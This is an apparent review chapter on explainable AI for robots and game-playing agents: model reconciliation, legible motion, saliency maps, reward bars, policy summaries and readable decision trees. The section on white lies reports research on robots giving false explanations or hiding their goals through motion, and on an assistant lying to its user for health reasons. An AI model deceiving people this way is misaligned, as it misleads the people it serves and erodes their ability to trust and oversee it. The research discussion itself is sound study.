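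People's ratings of the motion were less reliable than their reaction times. Participants tended to rate the legible motion as closer to what they would have expected, and a few wrongly described the direct motion as inefficient or as heading for the wrong cup at first. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were rationalising whichever motion had made their job easier. They tested this online with 16 people who had no goal to infer and only had to picture the robot's movement, then compare it with videos. About 70 per cent chose the predictable motion. A questionnaire given after a shared task may therefore be a poor guide to what people would have predicted beforehand.

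### Explicable planning

Explicable planning applies the idea of predictable motion to tasks with many steps. When a robot reaches for a cup in one continuous movement, a simple rule such as "take the shortest path" captures most of what people expect. In a longer task, a person may not see the point of every step. The robot therefore looks for a plan that achieves its goal and is also close to the best plan according to the person's model of the robot.

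Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe the usual method as replacing the planner's cost with a measure that combines cost and distance from the person's expectation. A simple version would minimise

cost of the plan + α × distance from the expected plan

where α sets how much efficiency the robot will give up. If its best route takes 40 seconds and the route a worker expects takes 44, and the distance between them counts as 1, the robot takes the expected route whenever α is above 4. Measuring the distance is harder than this suggests, because the planner rarely has the person's expectations written down. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a version that feeds several measures of the distance between plans into a regression model.

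An explicable robot spares people the work of reading an explanation, but it doesn't correct their mistaken beliefs. A worker who wrongly thinks the robot can't climb a ramp will never find out if the robot keeps avoiding ramps to meet that expectation. In other cases the expected plan is impossible, for example because the corridor the person has in mind is full of rubble. The robot then has to do something surprising and explain why.

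### Model reconciliation

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) observed in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that planners had traditionally explained their plans in terms of their own model, as if the listener shared it. They called this a soliloquy. A model here consists of the starting situation, the goal, and a list of actions with their costs, effects and required conditions. In their account, a plan needs explaining when it is the best one in the robot's model but not in the person's, and the explanation should correct the relevant differences between the two models.

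Their standard setting is search and rescue. A robot inside a damaged building has to reach a room, while a commander outside follows its progress on the original blueprint. Suppose that three corridors lead to the room:

| Corridor | Length | On the commander's blueprint | On the robot's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 m | Open | Rubble blocks it |
| B | 30 m | A wall closes it off | The wall has collapsed, but rubble blocks the far end |
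| C | 40 m | Open | Open |

The robot takes corridor C, which looks to the commander 20 metres longer than necessary. To explain its choice, the robot only needs to send the message "Rubble blocks corridor A." It can leave out the other differences between the two maps, such as a collapsed staircase at the other end of the building. On the corrected blueprint, A is blocked and B is walled off, so C is the shortest way.

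Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation. It is complete because the robot's plan π* is optimal in the corrected model *M*′, meaning that cost(π*, *M*′) equals the lowest cost of any plan in *M*′. It is minimal because no smaller set of corrections would make the plan optimal. The algorithm finds one by starting from the person's model and applying true corrections, one at a time and in combination, until the robot's plan becomes optimal.

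Such an explanation can stop working when the person learns something else that is true. If a drone shows the commander that the wall in corridor B has collapsed, B looks like an open 30-metre route and the robot seems to have made a mistake again. A monotonic explanation still holds if the person later learns about any of the remaining differences between the two models. The smallest one here tells the commander that rubble blocks both corridor A and the far end of corridor B. The commander can then learn about the wall, the staircase or anything else on the robot's map, and C will still be the best route. The algorithm for monotonic explanations starts instead with the robot's model and finds the largest set of facts that it can leave out.

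The same method applies to mistaken beliefs about what a robot can do. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over. The tucking looks pointless to a person who doesn't know this, and the minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm.

These explanations can be much shorter than a full list of differences. On a standard set of block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, two or three corrections were enough for a complete explanation and three to five for a monotonic one. But the search can be slow. On one problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. A faster approximation often found explanations of the same size.

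The mathematical guarantees may not hold for real people. They assume that the robot knows the person's model, which is plausible when both started with the same blueprint but less so otherwise. They also assume that the person can plan as well as the robot. A commander who hears about corridor A still has to work out that C is now the shortest route, and might not manage it in a building with fifty corridors.

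### How people give and judge these explanations

In 2019, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues published a study, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, of whether people explain plans this way themselves. In its first part, 22 students took the robot's role. For each of 12 plans, they saw the true map with the plan drawn on it, next to a teammate's outdated map. They then annotated the outdated map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and the best available. The researchers told 10 students to use as little information as possible and gave the other 12 no such limit.

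The researchers had predicted that people would leave out irrelevant details, but those without the limit mostly marked every difference between the maps. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the maps had so few differences that listing them all was no burden. If so, the maps were also a weak test of whether people value brevity. The study is even weaker evidence that people naturally explain by correcting each other's models, because the instructions had shown participants how to annotate a map. The researchers acknowledge this and say they took model differences as their starting point.

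*Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) put participants in the commander's position instead. They judged a robot's plans in a mock search mission, where explanations appeared as changes to their map. In some plans, the robot compromised by giving up some efficiency so that it would have less to explain. This made little difference to the commander, since both the compromise and the robot's own best plan looked suboptimal on the map before it was changed. The calculation behind the compromise included the burden on the robot but not the effort of examining a puzzling plan. Like the students in the IMPACT experiments, participants judged plans they could already see and did not have to predict them.

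*Towards understanding user preferences for explanation types* (2019) found that people preferred corrections about the effects of actions to other kinds of correction that the theory treats as interchangeable. Timing also matters. Zakershahrak and colleagues split explanations into parts and delivered each part when it became relevant during the task. People working with a simulated rover found this less mentally demanding and much preferred it. The robot has to choose the parts carefully, because a later correction can make an earlier action look wrong.

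### True explanations and white lies

Model reconciliation has a stronger claim to faithfulness than the scripted reasons in the unmanned-vehicle experiments, because every correction must agree with the model the planner used to choose its plan. If the robot reports rubble in corridor A, the rubble is on its map and affected the route. The explanation covers the knowledge behind the decision but not the search procedure that compared the routes.

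A short explanation can also leave the commander with a false reason for the robot's choice. After the message about corridor A, the commander correctly concludes that C is the best route, but believes that the robot avoided B because of a wall that is no longer standing. Although everything the robot reported was true, the commander could later make a bad decision, such as sending someone to shelter behind the wall. The monotonic explanation ensures that new information won't undermine the robot's plan, but it doesn't mention the wall either.

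More seriously, the requirement that corrections be true is a separate rule that a designer can remove, as Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out in 2017. Without it, the same search could produce explanations that contradict the robot's own map and still make its plan look optimal. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, give the example of a rescuer who follows a winding path because several piles of rubble block the direct one. If a teammate asks why, a true explanation would have to list all the piles. Falsely saying that a particular door is blocked would explain the path in a single message. The false explanation is just as complete and shorter, but a teammate who believes it may later avoid a usable door.

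Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people online what they thought of telling a teammate a white lie. One group imagined lying to a human teammate, another judged a robot that lied to a person, and the third imagined lying to a robot. People were fairly receptive, and about 60 per cent approved when a robot was lied to. When told that the teammate would probably find out, people no longer approved unless the teammate was a robot. Participants were giving opinions about an imagined mission, and none of them had to rely on a false explanation. They were also told that the lie would satisfy the teammate, so the survey can't show how often a real lie would.

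Another survey question concerned an explanation that was true but played no part in the planning. The rescuer tells the teammate that the left and right blocks of the building don't connect in the upper part of the map, although the rescuer planned the route from individual obstacles. With a human teammate, 15 per cent of people objected and more than half approved. Support was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation to a person. People may reasonably care more whether a statement is true and useful than whether the planner used it.

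Motion can mislead in the same way. The legibility calculation estimates which goal an observer will infer, so a planner could use it to make the wrong goal seem more likely. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) describes a single planning framework that can produce either explicable behaviour or behaviour that hides the robot's intentions. It also discusses a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to make them eat more healthily. In all these cases, a more accurate estimate of what a person believes makes it easier for the robot's designers to inform or mislead that person.

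### Robots without an explicit model

Many robots now run learned policies in the form of neural networks, which have no list of actions and conditions that an algorithm could compare with a person's beliefs. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes model reconciliation as independent of how the model is represented, so the method doesn't need a particular planning language, but it does need a model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines an explanation as an update that makes the robot's optimal plan optimal in the person's model too. A learned policy may have neither an explicit plan nor a model for judging whether a plan is optimal.

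Legible motion carries over to learned policies more easily, because the formula describes the observer's inference and doesn't depend on how the robot produced its path. An engineer could score a policy's movements for legibility, or reward legible movement during training. For explanations, an engineer could fit a separate, readable model to the policy's behaviour and reconcile the person's beliefs with that model. These explanations would be post hoc, and faithful to the policy only as far as the readable model matched it. A network's internal activations may also contain something like a plan, but reading it requires different methods.

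## Saliency maps, reward bars and example clips for game-playing agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, such as points in a game. The resulting policy is often a neural network that takes in the pixels on a screen and gives every possible move a score. Researchers have tried to explain such networks after training, mostly with agents that play video games for the Atari 2600 console. Saliency maps mark the parts of the screen that affect the agent's choice. Reward bars show what the agent expects to gain and lose by each action. Policy summaries are short collections of clips of the agent at work.

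### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the image that the agent sees. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues made these maps by blurring a small patch of the image, running the network again and measuring how much its output changed. The map is bright where blurring changes the output a lot, which in Pong might be around the ball, and dark where blurring changes nothing, which might be an empty corner.

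Let *I* be the current image and *A*(*I*) a blurred copy of it. For a location (*i*, *j*), the mask *M* is close to 1 at that location and fades to 0 around it. The altered image is

*I*′ = *I* · (1 − *M*) + *A*(*I*) · *M*

If π<sub>u</sub>(*I*) is the list of raw scores that the network gives to the possible actions, the saliency of the location is

*S*(*i*, *j*) = ½ ‖π<sub>u</sub>(*I*) − π<sub>u</sub>(*I*′)‖²

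Suppose the scores for up, stay and down are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 1.5 and 0.1. The differences are 1, −1 and 0. Their squares add up to 2, and the saliency is half that, or 1. Repeating this calculation with the blur at different points across the screen produces the map.

One of the agents beat the computer opponent in Pong more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But while the agent lined up the shot, the saliency map highlighted its own paddle and little else, not even the ball. They concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game always unfolded in the same way. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not report testing the agent against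 a different opponent.

The researchers tested the maps on agents with a known flaw. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and added a few dots to the top of the screen. For some agents the dots indicated the expert's most likely move, and for others they were random. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which ones relied on the dots.

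They then showed 31 students a Breakout agent of each kind, first without saliency maps and then with them. The number who correctly picked the agent with random dots as the more robust player rose from 11 (35.5 per cent) to 18 (58.1 per cent). The test favoured saliency maps because the flaw was tied to a place on the screen, which a saliency map can show.

Choosing the sounder of two agents is also different from predicting what either will do next. In a Pac-Man experiment, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that maps of the objects affecting the agent's decision helped people predict its behaviour no better than ordinary screenshots did.

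### Testing claims based on saliency maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents, in 11 papers, that cited a saliency map as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three of the 46 came with any further evidence. Some claims were hardly testable, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

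To test such claims, Atrey and colleagues used versions of Atari games that they could rearrange. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball bounces behind it and destroys many bricks at once. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

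If so, the glow should follow the tunnel wherever it goes. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole wall sideways, including the tunnel. The glow weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle with the wall did not restore the original pattern.

The researchers ran two more tests in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The on-screen score was often as salient as the agent's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score display, made it count down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or filled it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward, to varying degrees, usually because it died early. Yet the saliency of the score hardly changed, so nobody could have used the map to tell which alteration would reduce the reward most.

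The last test checked the researchers' impression that enemies glowed more brightly on the saliency map as they approached the agent's character. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on it.

One reason for these failures is that blurring produces images the game could never display, so the network's reaction to them may mean little. Blurring also leaves the situation in the game unchanged. A blurred enemy is as close as before, so the map can't directly test whether closeness matters.

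A bigger problem is that a saliency map only marks locations on the screen. "Tunnel" and "aiming" are the viewer's interpretations, and several interpretations can fit the same pixels. In Breakout, the highlighting depended heavily on where the tunnel was, which nobody would guess from a single map. In Amidar, the map correctly highlighted the score display, since changing the display hurt the agent's play, but it didn't show how the agent used the display.

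Atrey and colleagues tested three hypotheses of their own on one type of agent, so they did not show that the other published claims were false. Their Breakout agent might even have learned to aim only at tunnels in certain positions. The original map would then have been accurate, and the viewer would have been wrong to assume that it applied to all tunnels. An operator who made that assumption would still predict the agent's actions incorrectly.

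Defenders of saliency maps have tried to improve them. The formula above adds up the changes to every action's score, so a patch can be highlighted because it affects a move the agent was never likely to make. *Explain Your Move* (2019) introduced a method that focuses on features specific and relevant to the chosen action, and reported that people found the resulting maps easier to interpret. Its evidence includes a study of people solving chess puzzles. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) gives this study as an example of measuring what people can do with an explanation instead of asking their opinion of it.

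Other researchers have changed how they use the maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges that earlier work was mainly exploratory, and uses saliency to study what agents attend to systematically and quantitatively. Atrey and colleagues also considered the maps useful for generating hypotheses to test by other means. The method remains popular, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works that use it.

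### Reward bars

Many agents choose actions by estimating *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward they can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, with distant rewards counting for less. They then take the action with the highest estimate. This total gives no hint of what the agent expects to gain or lose. Reward decomposition splits it into named parts:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>c</sub> *Q*<sub>c</sub>(*s*, *a*)

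Each *c* is a type of reward, and *Q*<sub>c</sub> is the future reward of that type alone. A screen can show these values as a set of bars for each action.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a simple strategy game to test these bars. The agent controls a tank surrounded by four objects, such as forts and cities, and must attack one of them. It gains points when enemies suffer damage and loses points when it or its own side does. The agent has a separate neural network for each of six types of reward, and adds up their outputs. Suppose it has to choose between two enemy forts, and that four of the six types matter:

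| Expected future points | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy forts damaged | 60 | 25 | +35 |
| Enemy forts destroyed | 40 | 70 | −30 |
| Friendly forts damaged | −15 | −15 | 0 |
| Towns and cities damaged | −25 | −40 | +15 |
| Total, *Q*(*s*, *a*) | 60 | 40 | +20 |

The agent attacks the large fort. The totals show only that this action scores 20 points higher than the alternative. The bars show that it is expected to earn 30 fewer points for destroying forts, but 35 more for damaging them and 15 more for doing less harm to towns and cities. They also show that friendly forts did not affect the choice, because the expected damage to them is the same either way.

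Reward bars have a better claim to faithfulness than saliency maps because they show the numbers that the agent adds up and compares, but they don't explain how a network arrived at those numbers. The designer also has to split the reward into types before training, so an engineer can't add reward bars to a finished agent. This makes them only loosely a post-hoc explanation.

Reward bars can accurately show an agent's estimates even when those estimates are wrong about the game. In Anderson and colleagues' game, the trained agent often predicted heavy losses from harming its own side, even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned these estimates during training, when it sometimes made random moves and hit friendly units. It no longer made random moves after training, but its estimates still included the resulting losses. Only eight participants in the study noticed this mistake,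 and all eight had seen the bars.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

The study had 124 participants with no training in AI, split into four groups. One group saw only the game and the agent's actions. A second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars, and the fourth saw both. The maps showed the effect of meaningful changes to the game, such as turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health, rather than the effect of blurring pixels.

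All participants worked through the same 14 decisions. At each one, they predicted which object the tank would attack and gave a reason, then saw what it did, along with whatever explanation their group received. Their predictions tested whether earlier explanations helped them predict what the tank would do in a new situation. This task was harder than answering the questions about the robotic mule in the previous decade's military studies, which people could answer from predictions on the display. After the last decision, participants described in their own words how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

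People who had seen both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than those who had seen neither. The bars also made a significant difference when the researchers compared everyone who had seen them with everyone who hadn't. The equivalent difference for saliency maps fell just short of significance.

The scoring may have favoured the bars. A quarter of the basic marks were for writing that the agent tried to maximise its score, and the researchers had introduced the bars in the tutorial as the agent's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who made this point, 36 had seen the bars, and some of them may have been repeating the tutorial.

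The predictions were much less encouraging. No group became more accurate over the session, and the best explanation changed from one decision to the next:

| Situation | How the groups did |
|---|---|
| An enemy tank was on the map (3 decisions) | Both groups with reward bars predicted better than both groups without them |
| Decisions 6, 9 and 11 | People with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best |
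| The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies (2 decisions) | No group did better than random guessing |

The bars helped people predict what the agent would do around tanks, because it oddly ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack. Many people without the bars expected it to protect a city that a tank was threatening. At decision 6, people with no explanation could find the right answer by simply picking the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen.

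Anderson and colleagues did not report a combined accuracy score for all 14 decisions, arguing that the opposite effects would cancel out. The study therefore found no general improvement in prediction, even in the group that described the agent best. An operator who can explain an agent's overall strategy may still be unable to predict its next action.

The explanations also took effort to use. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer report on the study, found that people with reward bars rated the task as significantly more mentally demanding than people with saliency maps alone. The group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Participants had up to eight minutes for most decisions, far longer than an operator would usually have.

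### Clips of important moments

Saliency maps and reward bars explain one decision at a time. A policy summary instead shows a person how the agent behaves in a few selected situations before they start working with it. Picking the clips at random would mostly produce uneventful ones. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, from 2018, looks for states in which the choice of action matters most, according to the agent's own estimates. The importance of a state is

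*I*(*s*) = max<sub>a</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min<sub>a</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Suppose Pac-Man is in an empty corridor, and the agent values its possible moves at 205, 201 and 198 points. The state's importance is the difference between the highest and lowest values, which is 7. At a junction with a ghost approaching from the left, the agent might value going right at 200, up at 150 and left at −300. The importance is then 500, so the algorithm ranks the junction above the corridor. It collects the most important states along with the moments around them, and a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids clips that are too similar.

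A clip accurately shows what the agent did, but the selection of clips can mislead. An agent that hasn't learned that ghosts are dangerous may value all its moves near a ghost about equally. The algorithm would then rate the encounter as unimportant and might leave out the situation in which a person should step in.

Tobias Huber and colleagues tested whether example clips and saliency maps helped people understand agents that played Ms. Pac-Man. Participants saw either clips of important states, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, or randomly chosen clips, with or without saliency maps on top. Those who saw important states understood the agents significantly better. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, although there was some evidence that the maps helped people identify what information the agent relied on.

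For this reason, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. Its two user studies found significant benefits from both the bars and the summaries. The benefit from the bars fits Anderson and colleagues' finding that reward bars improved people's descriptions more clearly than saliency maps did.

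### Deciding when to take over from a driving agent

More recent work has tried to choose clips that help people make a particular decision. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) considers a person who can take over from an agent for a limited time but incurs a penalty for doing so. For example, a driver who takes over too rarely lets the agent make dangerous mistakes, while one who takes over constantly gets little benefit from the agent. The driver needs to know where the agent performs badly, which may not be where the agent estimates that its choices matter most.

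They proposed three ways of scoring a set of clips and tested one of them for the takeover decision. It uses a computer program as a stand-in for the viewer. The program learns from the clips to predict the agent's actions, then makes predictions for driving it hasn't seen. The score is the average of

log *P*(*a* | *s*)

where *P*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the program gave to the action the agent actually took. A probability of 0.9 scores −0.11 and a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69, so better predictions bring the score closer to zero. A search algorithm then looks for the set of clips with the best score.

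The researchers built a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a highway but could perform only one action, either accelerating or slowing down, in the leftmost lane. Participants watched five clips from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set. They then saw ten pairs of paused driving scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over from the car. Five of the pairs had a correct answer. Among 160 participants, those who had seen the high-scoring clips did significantly better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to recognise that the car needed help in the left lane.

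In an earlier pilot, participants watched a summary of one agent and tried to pick out that agent from several others. If the summary included a collision, they tended to choose an agent that crashed, regardless of how fast the agents drove or how they changed lanes. People apparently give a collision more weight than other moments, while a program that learns from clips can treat it like any other, so a summary that is ideal for the program may give a person the wrong impression.

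The main study also compared good clips only with poor ones. It didn't include a group that saw no clips, or one that saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. Participants had to choose one of two paused scenes, whereas a real driver must notice a problem while the car is moving and may not need to intervene at all.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

An engineer can train a simpler model to imitate a neural network and show people that model instead. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) applied this to games with many possible actions. They ran each trained agent for 1,000 games and recorded its action in every state. For Atari games, a network compressed each screen into 16 numbers. They then used the recorded actions to fit two kinds of equation and a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions leading to an action. They also calculated Shapley values, which divide the credit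 for an output among the inputs, to show how much each number influenced the agent.

The trees often played almost as well as the original agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, they matched the scores of two agents almost exactly. In RoadRunner, a chase game, they achieved 98.9 and 102.7 per cent of the originals' scores. They did worse in LunarLander, where the player lands a spacecraft, achieving between 45.6 and 81.8 per cent of the originals' scores.

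A copy can earn a similar score to the original and still behave differently. For one LunarLander agent, the tree chose the same action in 78 per cent of states but earned less than half the agent's score. One of the equations agreed with the agent in 73 per cent of states and earned almost twice its score. An operator who used that equation to anticipate the agent would be wrong about a quarter of the time and would expect it to score far higher than it does. Even if two models always chose the same action, they might arrive at it in different ways.

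Qian and colleagues also tested the Ms. Pac-Man tree with 50 people. Each participant received the numbers describing four game states and followed the tree to an action. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's output. They also recorded response times and asked participants how much they trusted the tree. They concluded that the method preserves people's understanding and trust.

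But the participants only had to follow a flowchart correctly, not predict the original agent, and they could do that without understanding anything about Ms. Pac-Man. The tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and the researchers acknowledge that these features have no explicit meaning. A person who traced the tree perfectly could not say whether feature 13 had anything to do with a ghost. The LunarLander trees are easier to understand because they use quantities such as the craft's speed and angle, but the study didn't test them with people. Where a tree plays as well as the network, an engineer could run the tree instead, and people could then read the rules that choose the agent's actions.

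## Teammates that show their decision rules or next subtask

Some agents choose their actions with a decision tree that people can read. Others use one neural network to pick a named subtask, such as fetching an onion, and another to carry it out, so people can read which subtask the agent has chosen. Researchers have tested both designs in cooperative video games, where people have to use the information while they play.

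### The two games

In Minecraft, players collect materials such as wood and stone, craft them into tools and parts, and build with them. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) asked people to build a four-level house in the game with help from an agent. The agent could chop wood, mine stone and craft simple items, and it left its surplus in a chest for the person to use. Only the person could build. The two could not talk, but a window on the person's screen showed the game from the agent's point of view.

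Overcooked-AI, a research version of the game Overcooked, is a standard test of how well agents work with people. Two cooks share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as possible in a limited time. They put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which usually earns the team 20 points. They have to divide up the work, because if both fetch a dish for the same soup, one of them wastes a trip. They also can't walk through each other, so they have to stay out of each other's way. It therefore helps each player to know which job the other cook will do next and which way that cook will go.

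### Status messages and full trees in Minecraft

Paleja and colleagues wrote the Minecraft agent's rules by hand, as two small decision trees with four possible outcomes each. One tree inferred what the person was doing, such as building or chopping. The other tree used this inference to choose the agent's next action, and changed as the work moved through five phases.

The researchers compared no explanation, a status message, and the full tree with its active branch highlighted. The status message was a short phrase naming the tree's current outcome, such as "Chop Birch Wood". Both explanations were faithful because they came straight from the rules the agent was running.

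In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the game stopped and they answered multiple-choice questions based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness:

| | Status message | Full tree |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the situation | No significant difference from no explanation | No significant difference from no explanation |
| Understanding the agent's decisions | Better than no explanation | Better than no explanation and better than the status message |
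| Predicting the agent | No significant improvement | Better than no explanation |

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues list the questions in a supplement. One prediction question asked what the agent would do after its current action if the person repeated theirs, and another asked what the person should do to get the agent to chop wood. People can't answer either question from a status message that names only the current action, but a person who remembers the tree can work out the answer by following a different branch. The questions about understanding were also easier for people who had seen the tree, because several asked whether the agent considered a particular fact, such as the amount of wood in the chest, and the tree showed the facts it used.

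The second experiment tested whether the explanations helped people finish the house. Thirty people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built it three times with the agent, once with each display. The researchers told them they were playing with three different agents, although the agent followed the same rules each time. Participants had already built the house alone, and their times fell into two clusters. The researchers called the 17 people in the faster cluster experts and the 13 in the slower one novices.

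Novices finished significantly faster with the status message than with either no explanation or the full tree. The tree gave them no significant benefit over no explanation. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without. About half the participants saw both the tree the agent used to choose its actions and the tree it used to infer what the participant was doing. The rest saw only the first. Experts who saw both trees were slower than experts who saw one.

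The full tree was therefore the best display for predicting the agent, but it did not help either group build faster. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the effort of reading it outweighed the benefit, especially for experts, who may already have known what to expect from a helpful agent. That is plausible, but their workload questionnaire showed no significant difference between the displays. They also didn't measure situation awareness in the second experiment, because stopping for questions would have disrupted the building. People placing blocks may hardly look at a tree that they would have time to study if they were only watching. The researchers also added the division into experts and novices late in the analysis, and it left small groups.

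Participants rated the agent as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its tree than when they had no explanation. Experts and novices gave similar ratings even though explanations slowed the experts down, so ratings were a poor measure of performance, as in the RoboLeader experiments.

### A learned tree that people could edit

Writing rules by hand works only if someone already knows good rules. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a decision tree for Overcooked, then let people edit it (*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*).

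Trees are hard to train by trial and error. A small change to a yes-or-no rule usually has no effect at all, and occasionally sends the agent down a completely different branch. The researchers therefore began with a softer version of each rule, which gives a number between 0 and 1:

*y* = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*w* · *x* − *b*)))

Here *x* is a list of 13 yes-or-no facts about the kitchen, such as what each cook is holding. The weights *w* set how much each fact matters, *b* is a threshold, and α sets how sharp the rule is. Suppose "the pot is full" has a weight of 1, every other fact has a weight of 0, *b* is 0.5 and α is 4. The value of *y* is then 0.88 when the pot is full and 0.12 when it isn't. Training can adjust these numbers gradually.

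To make the rule readable, the method keeps only one fact and rounds *y* to 1 or 0, so the agent follows a single branch. The method ignores this rounding when it calculates how to improve the weights.

Each branch ends in a set of probabilities for actions such as "get an onion", and the agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities. A person who reads the tree perfectly might therefore learn only that the agent has an 80 per cent chance of fetching an onion. The researchers also tried trees without this randomness, but those trees did not learn to play as well.

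Large trees learned better than small ones, so the researchers started with trees that had 256 outcomes and then removed the branches that the agent could never reach. For example, if one rule has established that the pot is full, a later branch for a pot that isn't full can never apply. This left trees with two outcomes in one kitchen and three in the other, and did not change how the agents behaved.

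The trees scored well below neural networks in simulation. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, where the cooks have to pass items across a barrier, the tree averaged 315 points and the neural network 403, on a scale that gives more points per soup than usual. In Optional Collaboration, where the cooks can work separately but earn more for soups that combine onions and tomatoes, the averages were 171 and 295. Readability may not account for the entire gap, because the researchers trained the network with a varied population of partners and the tree with just one. A simple hand-written strategy for sharing ingredients beat both in Optional Collaboration, with a score of 408.

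Fifty people then played four rounds in each kitchen, in groups of ten:

| Agent | What people did between rounds |
|---|---|
| Learned tree | Read the tree and edited it |
| Learned tree that retrained for five minutes on their play | Read the updated tree |
| Learned tree | Read the tree |
| Learned tree | Took a break without seeing the tree |
| Neural network | Took a break |

People who could read the tree did not score measurably higher than people who played with the same agent without seeing its rules. Editing the tree helped only in the Optional Collaboration kitchen, where people who edited it improved significantly over the four rounds and scored significantly higher in the last round than people who only read it. The editors' scores did not differ significantly from those of people who played with the neural network. In Forced Coordination, the neural network did better than all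 the trees, although several people who edited their tree beat the neural network's best score in the third or fourth round.

Higher scores after editing don't show that people understood the agent better. Editing changes the agent, so the scores may have risen because it had better rules. The researchers also did not ask anyone to predict its actions. Reading the tree may have been useless because people who had already played a round with the agent could learn little from a tree with two or three outcomes. People may also have understood the agent's weaknesses but been unable to do anything about them. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, the displayed tree provided observability, and the editor added directability.

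Editing also suited some people better than others. Participants familiar with decision trees improved more in Optional Collaboration, and opinions of the editor varied widely. Its average usability score was 58, and the researchers counted scores above 75 as good.

More recent work suggests that readable rules need not reduce performance so much. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write a tree of if-then rules for Overcooked. An agent following the tree played with a partner, and the language model then used a record of the game to rewrite the branches that had caused problems. Like the Minecraft agent, the finished agent uses one tree to predict what its partner will do and another to choose its own action.

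With unfamiliar AI partners, the rule-based agent outscored six neural-network agents in four of the five kitchens, whichever cook it played. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, it averaged about 117 points, against about 86 for the best network. These scores don't measure whether a person who reads the agent's rules can predict what it will do.

### Subtasks as explanations

*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) presents HA2 (Hierarchical Ad Hoc Agents), an Overcooked agent designed on the theory that people coordinate at the level of subtasks. It is made of two neural networks, a manager and a worker. The manager picks one of twelve subtasks, such as "pick up onion from dispenser", "place onion in pot" or "serve soup", including a catch-all for unknown activity. The worker then chooses a single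 move, either a step in one of four directions, an interaction with an object, or staying still.

The subtask names are a shared representation, meaning a description that both the agent's software and the person can use. At each step *t*, the agent calculates

*z*<sub>t</sub> = π<sub>manager</sub>(*o*<sub>t</sub>)

*a*<sub>t</sub> = π<sub>worker</sub>(*o*<sub>t</sub>, *z*<sub>t</sub>)

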